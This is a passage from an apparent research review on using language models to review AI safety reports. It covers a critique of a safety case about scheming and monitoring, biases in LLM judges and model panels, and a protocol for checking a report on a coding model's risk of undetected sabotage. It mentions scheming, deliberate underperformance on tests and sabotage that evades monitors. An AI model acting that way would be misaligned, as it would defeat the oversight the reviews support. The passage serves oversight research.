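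The table sorts the main findings and open questions by what a reviewer would need in order to settle them.

| Finding or question | What a reviewer would need |
|---|---|
| The top claim covers all severe harm, but the argument covers only scheming | The published case |
| "Severe harm" has no definition, and "internal deployment" could mean DeepMind or all of Google | The published case |
| Nine of the 11 awareness tests depend on the same step, changing a configuration file | The published case |
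| The case cites "threat modelling and examples" for a claim about human oversight but contains neither | The published case |
| A source cited for the need for awareness also describes failures that don't require it | The cited source |
| Severe harm has happened without stealth | General knowledge or a web search |
| Which tools, memory and permissions does the deployed system have? | Internal documents |
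| Do the monitors and human overseers catch misbehaviour in practice? | Logs, monitor outputs and tests of the controls |
| Did the model deliberately do badly on the tests? | Further experiments on the model |

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and made all of these findings from public material. A model with web access could have read the same material, so its ability to make these findings would depend on skill rather than access. Several of the findings resemble the overclaims and contradictions that models can already catch in research papers, but the study did not compare the reviewers with a model. Such a comparison would need careful scoring, because DeepMind had already acknowledged ten of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' list, and a model could match those ten by repeating DeepMind's own caveats.

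A reviewer also has to decide how strict to be. The team judged the case as a justification for deploying Gemini, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for that purpose or published it as exploratory research. Some of the gaps they found, such as the lack of a formal hazard log, would matter much less in a research paper.

To answer the questions that the public material couldn't, Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers let trusted reviewers run tests themselves, read transcripts and logs, and watch the monitors at work. Where that isn't possible, they ask for detailed descriptions of the system, sample logs and examples of near misses. A model reviewer would need the same access to answer those questions.

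## Which methods control these biases?

The surest way to stop a label or an earlier score from affecting a review is to leave it out of the model's input. That doesn't work for wording, because it is part of the document. To reduce biases from wording and similar features, researchers have tried changing the model's instructions or combining several reviews, with mixed results. Most of their experiments used chat answers, exam questions or single sentences. A few used research papers, and none used safety reports.

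### Removing names, filenames and metadata

Blinding a document is meant to prevent label effects, which Macharla Vasu and colleagues found could turn a rejection into an acceptance. It involves deleting the authors' names, affiliations and acknowledgements, giving the file a neutral name, and removing hidden text and document properties.

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, had GPT-4o-mini review ten recent papers from the journal PNAS many times, sometimes with invented authors and sometimes with no authors listed. The model recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often when the paper had a named author, a difference equal to about a quarter of the average rejection rate. Blinding therefore made the model slightly stricter, but not necessarily more accurate, because all ten papers had already passed review at a leading journal.

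GPT-4o-mini still identified who wrote 6 of the 10 papers after the names were deleted, because earlier versions or press coverage had entered its training data. Howell and colleagues changed the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify the authors. Even then, a model might recognise the work of a large, well-funded lab without identifying which one. Safety reports are probably harder to blind than papers, since they describe the developer's own products, tests and earlier reports.

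Popov suggests scrambling metadata, but warns that writing habits and invisible watermarks are harder to remove. Blinding would not have removed the preference that GPT and Gemini showed for their own family's writing. It treats documents alike, but the score under a neutral filename isn't necessarily correct. In Popov's first study, Claude gave the texts lower average scores when the filename contained no name.

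Formatting can also affect a comparison. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that four of five models strongly preferred answers with headings, bullet points and bold text to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four models chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Putting both documents in the same format prevents differences in formatting from affecting the comparison.

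### Judging in both orders

To control for position bias, a researcher runs each comparison twice, swapping the order of the documents the second time. The verdict stands if it is the same both times. Otherwise, one common rule is to call a tie.

Soumik tested this and other controls on chat answers, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all now old. One test set, MT-Bench, contained 400 ordinary pairs of answers with human preferences, including ties. The other, LLMBar, contained about 200 pairs in which one answer was clearly better but the other was superficially appealing. The table shows the average change in agreement with the human verdicts, in percentage points, with the range across the five models in brackets.

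| Control | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
| Both orders | +2.1 (+0.7 to +4.7) | −6.1 (−11.1 to −1.5) |
| Fixed rubric | +1.0 (−1.0 to +2.2) | −1.4 (−8.0 to +2.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +2.2 (+0.2 to +7.2) | +4.6 (0 to +13.0) |
| All three together | +4.7 (−0.5 to +11.5) | −4.6 (−13.0 to +4.0) |

Many of the MT-Bench gains could be due to chance. Only two or three of the 20 remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (the paper gives both numbers), and all of those come from Claude and Gemini Flash.

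Swapping the order of the answers made every model less accurate on LLMBar because conflicting verdicts were recorded as ties. One answer in each pair is always better, so a tie is always wrong. A model that picks the right answer in one order and the wrong one in the other would be right half the time with a single call, but never under this rule. The swap still identifies verdicts that depend on the order, and a conference could send those papers to a person instead of recording a tie.

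Reviewers who have only one safety report, and so can't swap the order of two documents, can still vary the order of the criteria. Changing that order changed the scores in experiments by Xu and colleagues.

### Starting fresh sessions

To prevent anchoring, each review should start in a new conversation, with memory off and no earlier scores or reviews in files the model can open. Howell and colleagues did this by sending every request separately, so nothing carried over.

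In the anchoring experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, leaving out the note about an earlier failed attempt avoided an average drop of 0.71 points in Claude's scores.

A fresh session doesn't remove anything the model learned in training, which could include published reviews of earlier reports. A fresh start is also difficult to arrange when the reviewer can search a company's internal messages, as Anthropic's warning against reading earlier reviews shows. The new review may also miss a correct criticism that an earlier one made. To avoid losing such criticisms, a developer can ask for an independent review first, then show the model the earlier one and record what changes.

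### Rubrics and claim-by-claim checks

A fixed rubric defines the criteria and what each score means before anyone reviews a document, which should keep the standard from shifting between documents. In Soumik's tests, a rubric covering accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning made little difference to most models and lowered Llama's agreement on LLMBar by 8 points.

Detailed instructions have helped more with finding faults. In the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, for example, a checklist greatly improved Gemini's detection of mathematical errors. A rubric may therefore be more useful for telling a model where to look than for deciding how much each fault should count.

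Different models can also misapply a rubric in the same way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automatic judge. The developer of one decision model warned that it might interpret negation and a statement's scope too literally. Language models explicitly told to pay attention to both still made nearly all the errors that this model had made confidently, even with more reasoning. The cause is unclear. The judges may share assumptions from training, but the rubric may also omit conventions that the human raters knew.

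Step-by-step reasoning performed best overall in Soumik's tests, though most of the gain came from Claude. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* tried a version called "tree of thoughts", in which a model develops and evaluates intermediate steps, and it did poorly in this small trial on research papers. The model correctly placed every paper from the second quarter of the journal rankings and none from the bottom half, which suggests the method pushed it towards one middle category. The model worked from abstracts, which gave it little to reason about.

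In a claim-by-claim check, the reviewer lists a report's main claims, then checks what evidence supports each one and whether that evidence covers the whole claim. This makes it harder for a good overall impression to hide a weak step. The closest measured result comes from Nguyen and colleagues, whose passage-by-passage system detected nearly twice as many planted reasoning errors as a single prompt. The method depends on the model's judgement of each claim, and the models tested by Chen and colleagues missed most of the edits that should have changed their verdict. Claim-by-claim checking also misses problems that no single claim contains, such as a test that the report never mentions.

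### Finding faults before giving a score

When a model gives a score and its reasons together, the reasons may merely rationalize the score. One way to separate them is to have the model list possible faults in one session without scoring the document. People then check the list, and a new session or a human reviewer reaches a verdict using only the confirmed faults. This should also limit leniency, because a lenient reviewer would have to explain why a confirmed fatal flaw doesn't matter.

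The argument for separating faults from scores is stronger than the evidence. In tests by Dycke and Gurevych, reviewing systems gave papers with faulty reasoning much the same scores as sound ones. Separation should solve this problem, but the tests didn't measure whether it does. Teo and colleagues credit their system's results partly to its design, which puts understanding the paper before writing the review, and partly to the underlying model. Those results are for the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of separation.

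A model's criticisms are easier to check if it has to quote the relevant passage and explain the problem for each fault. An ordinary program can then confirm that the quotation appears in the document. This would catch some inventions, such as the descriptions in Alharbi's test of figures the model hadn't seen. Wang and colleagues recommend mandatory citations and scores tied to explicit evidence, but they don't measure the effect of either. A criticism can be mistaken even if its quotation is real. Requiring a quotation for every fault could also discourage the model from reporting omissions, which have no passage to quote. For these, the model should instead name the section where the missing information belongs.

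The wording of the request needs a control too. A neutral question avoids suggesting an answer, but it can't remove the effect of the document's wording. In the experiments with confident and cautious versions of papers, the preference for confident writing persisted under every neutral request. Another approach is to ask one session to argue as strongly as possible that the evidence supports a conclusion, and another to argue that it doesn't, so that a person can compare the reasons.

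Averaging scores from the two sessions would bias the result against the document, because hostile instructions moved some of ChatGPT's scores much more than sympathetic ones did in the experiment by Thelwall and colleagues. The method is more promising as a way to collect arguments, but it has not yet been tested directly on reviews.

### Telling the model to ignore the bias

A request that warns the model about a specific bias can reduce that bias. Yin, Wu and colleagues tested this in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) with Claude Opus 4.6 and two open-weight models on seven biases, using 500 examples for each. For authority bias, the wrong answer cited an invented study or institution and the right answer didn't. The warning raised Claude's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6%, and Gemma 4's from 51.0% to 74.8%. Across the 21 combinations of model and bias, the warning improved results in 13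 and worsened them by at most 2 percentage points in 7.

They also had each model judge without a warning, look for signs of the bias in its own verdict, and then decide again. This helped in 20 of the 21 combinations. It worked less well than a warning did on invented citations, because the model often recognised that a citation was fake but still concluded its verdict was unbiased. Claude initially got 106 of these questions wrong. Criticising its own verdict corrected 28 of them, while the warning corrected 62.

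A reviewer won't always know which bias to name. When Claude used self-criticism to look for "any systematic bias", it did as well as before on the test of position bias. On the test of bias towards longer answers, its accuracy rose only from 94.0% to 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when it looked for that bias specifically.

The new tests of authority, confidence and formatting may overstate the benefit, because the wrong answer always had the attractive feature. A model that distrusted every citation would have scored well. The tests would also need to include pairs in which the right answer has the citations. Without such pairs, we can't rule out that a warning against confident wording only teaches a reviewer to mark down safety reports whose confidence is justified.

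Kapetanovic and colleagues told a model to disregard the note about an earlier attempt, and in a separate test asked it to reason step by step. Neither instruction reduced the note's total effect on the model's scores, although they tried only one combination of model and task. The warning somewhat improved accuracy in their test on company messages. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that reasoning reduced anchoring the most, but that no method removed it. Deleting the earlier score, where possible, is safer than telling the model to ignore it.

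Instructions can also have side effects, as Shapira and colleagues found with instructions against sycophancy. A developer who adds one should check that the reviewer still responds to good objections.

### Repeated calls and panels of models

Calling one model repeatedly reduces random noise but not the model's systematic biases. A panel of models from different developers can also reduce these biases. Each model reviews the same document separately, and the panel's result is the average score or the majority vote.

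Averaging scores across models reduces bias when the models' biases point in different directions. In Popov's first study, putting an AI model's name in the filename, rather than a person's name or none, changed scores by −0.09 points for GPT, +0.12 for Claude and −0.20 for Gemini. The average effect across the three models was −0.06. In his second study, all three models marked down documents with AI names by similar amounts, so averaging would have removed none of the bias. A panel's average can also hide larger effects on individual documents.

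Shared errors limit panels in the same way. Suppose $k$ models make errors of equal variance, and the correlation between any two models' errors is $\rho$. Their average is then only as precise as the average of this many independent models:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 count as about 2.2 uncorrelated models. Adding more models with the same correlation can never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

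Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and the best model 84.2%.

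Agreement among the models was also weaker evidence than it seemed. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent models with the same error rates. Changing the wording or the randomness of the answers hardly affected the correlation, and step-by-step reasoning increased it. Weighted voting and other methods of combining verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected of independent models.

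Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result. The nine models still counted as only 2.7 independent models on the sentences where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent people, so human panels also share errors, but less than models do.

Newer and more accurate models may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of chat answers. Each model picked the better answer 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so their three votes gave only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than a single model, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent.

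Choosing models from different developers may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors. But Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 among leading models from different developers, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. Kohli also found only a small difference, and his three most similar pairs each combined models from different families.

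Mixing strong and weak models made their errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8, but this did not guarantee a more accurate vote. The larger panel was less accurate than GPT, Claude and Grok alone on one dataset (91.5% compared with 93.3%) and more accurate on another (71.3% compared with 68.0%).

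These results concern panels that vote. When the task is to find faults, a panel can instead pool its findings, because only one model needs to notice a wrong total if a person then checks it. In Litvak's test, all the systems together found many more planted errors than the best system alone. But pooling leaves more false alarms to check, and it can't find errors that every model misses, such as some of the deletions in that test.

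### Correcting an average with expert scores

A small set of expert scores can correct a model that is too generous or too harsh on average. Suppose a model scores 1,000 documents and their mean is 6.4. Experts score a random sample of 50, and their scores average 0.7 points lower than the model's on the same documents. The corrected mean is:

$$6.4 - 0.7 = 5.7$$

If the differences between the experts' and the model's scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average difference has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.14. Uncertainty in the mean of the 1,000 model scores brings the total standard error to about 0.15. The 95% interval for the mean score that experts would give is therefore roughly 5.4 to 6.0. The calculation depends on random sampling, because a sample of mostly weak papers would exaggerate the model's leniency.

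The correction doesn't work nearly as well for a single document. If the model gives a paper 6.4, subtracting 0.7 gives 5.7, but the experts' score could easily be anywhere from 3.7 to 7.7, because the difference between the model's score and the experts' still varies across papers with a standard deviation of 1. With a pass mark of 5.0, the experts would fail about 24% of papers with a corrected score of 5.7. Scoring 5,000 more papers would give an almost perfect estimate of the average leniency but leave this 24% unchanged. If the model is most lenient towards weak papers, subtracting the same amount from every score also leaves weak papers' scores too high and makes good papers' scores too low.

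The model's scores are also worth using only if they agree fairly well with the experts'. Suppose both sets of scores have a standard deviation of $s$ and correlate at $r$. The variance of the differences is $2s^2(1-r)$, which is smaller than the variance of the experts' scores, $s^2$, only when $r$ is above 0.5. Below that, averaging the 50 expert scores alone would be better.

Giving the model's scores less weight avoids this problem. With the best weight, the variance becomes $s^2(1-r^2)$ when the model has scored a very large number of documents. At a correlation of 0.15, the highest that Akella and colleagues found using abstracts, the model would reduce the number of expert scores needed by about 2%. At 0.59, the correlation between the two NeurIPS committees, the reduction would be 35%.

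Even a better method may be limited in how many expert labels it can save. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number needed by more than half.

Hossain and colleagues also recommend using expert-checked cases to estimate each model's accuracy, find shared errors and choose a voting method. When they used such cases to choose between a simple majority and more complicated rules on eight outside datasets, they selected the simple majority every time.

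For safety reports, a developer would first need enough comparable reports with expert scores, but it publishes only a few each year. Readers also need a verdict on a single report rather than an average across several.

### A protocol for a safety report

The controls can be combined into a protocol for reviewing one report. The table separates what experiments support from what rests on reasoning. The experiments used papers and other texts, so applying their results to safety reports also takes some reasoning.

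| Step | Evidence | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the requests, models and number of runs | Selecting versions by their scores inflates the result | A fixed plan makes selection easier to detect |
| Prepare a blinded copy | Names and filenames change scores | Blinding will work on a report full of the developer's own terms |
| Run matched-pair checks | The method can detect shifts of 0.1 points | The result will help readers interpret this report's review |
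| Collect claim-level findings from several models | Detailed checks and pooled findings catch more planted errors | Quotations and opposing requests will improve the findings |
| Have people verify the findings | Models raise false alarms and can be unanimously wrong | People with access to the records will catch the mistakes |
| Publish the prompts and all the reviews | Different requests and repeated runs give different reviews | Outsiders will be able to spot selective reporting |

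Suppose a developer has drafted a 150-page report concluding that its coding model is unlikely to sabotage work undetected. (The figures in this example are invented.) Before the first review, someone who didn't write the report chooses two leading models from different companies and a smaller open-weight model, and sets the requests and the number of runs. The developer can run the open-weight model on its own computers, which helps if it doesn't want to send the full draft to a rival.

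To blind the report, the organiser replaces the company's name with "the developer" and the model's name with "Model A". They also rename internal tests, remove references to earlier reports and check for hidden text. In separate sessions, they ask each reviewer model to guess who wrote the report. One model names the right company because it recognises a test, so the organiser rewrites the description of that test and tries again. If the model still recognises the company, the published review should state that the blinding failed.

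Next, each model scores how well the evidence supports the conclusion, from 0 to 10, in 35 fresh sessions with the original copy and 35 with the blinded one. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, 35 sessions per copy give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 points. One model averages 7.1 with the original and 6.8 with the blinded copy, a difference of 0.3 points (95% interval about 0.16 to 0.44). The organiser therefore reports a label effect and uses the blinded copy from then on.

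They also test a change that should lower the score. In the original report, the model sabotaged a project undetected in 3 of 40 attempts. An altered copy raises this to 13 of 40 but keeps the same reassuring conclusion. If a reviewer's score hardly falls, its stable verdicts on the other copies don't show that it is reliable. The organiser can also plant a few subtler errors, such as a missing caveat, to see which ones the reviewers find.

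For the main review, the organiser lists the 20 claims on which the conclusion depends. In fresh sessions without scores, each model quotes the evidence for every claim, explains any gap between the claim and the evidence, and lists any missing information. The models make the best case for the claim in half of the sessions and the best case against it in the other half. After a program checks the quotations and someone merges the duplicates, 40 possible problems remain.

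Two people with access to the test records check all 40, without knowing how many models raised each one. They confirm 12, reject 21 and can't settle the other 7 without more tests. Because the models may all miss the same problems, the two people also examine several claims that the models didn't criticise and make their own list of missing tests. As Graydon and Lehman warn, nobody knows how well people supervise this kind of work, so the two should check separately before they compare findings. They then base their verdict on the confirmed problems and the unanswered questions, not on an average of the models' scores.

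The developer publishes the requests, the model versions, the results of the matched-pair checks and every review, including reviews of earlier drafts. Beside each of the 40 findings, it records what the people decided and whether the report changed. If it withholds findings because the details could help someone misuse the model, it states how many it withheld and what kind of problem each concerned.
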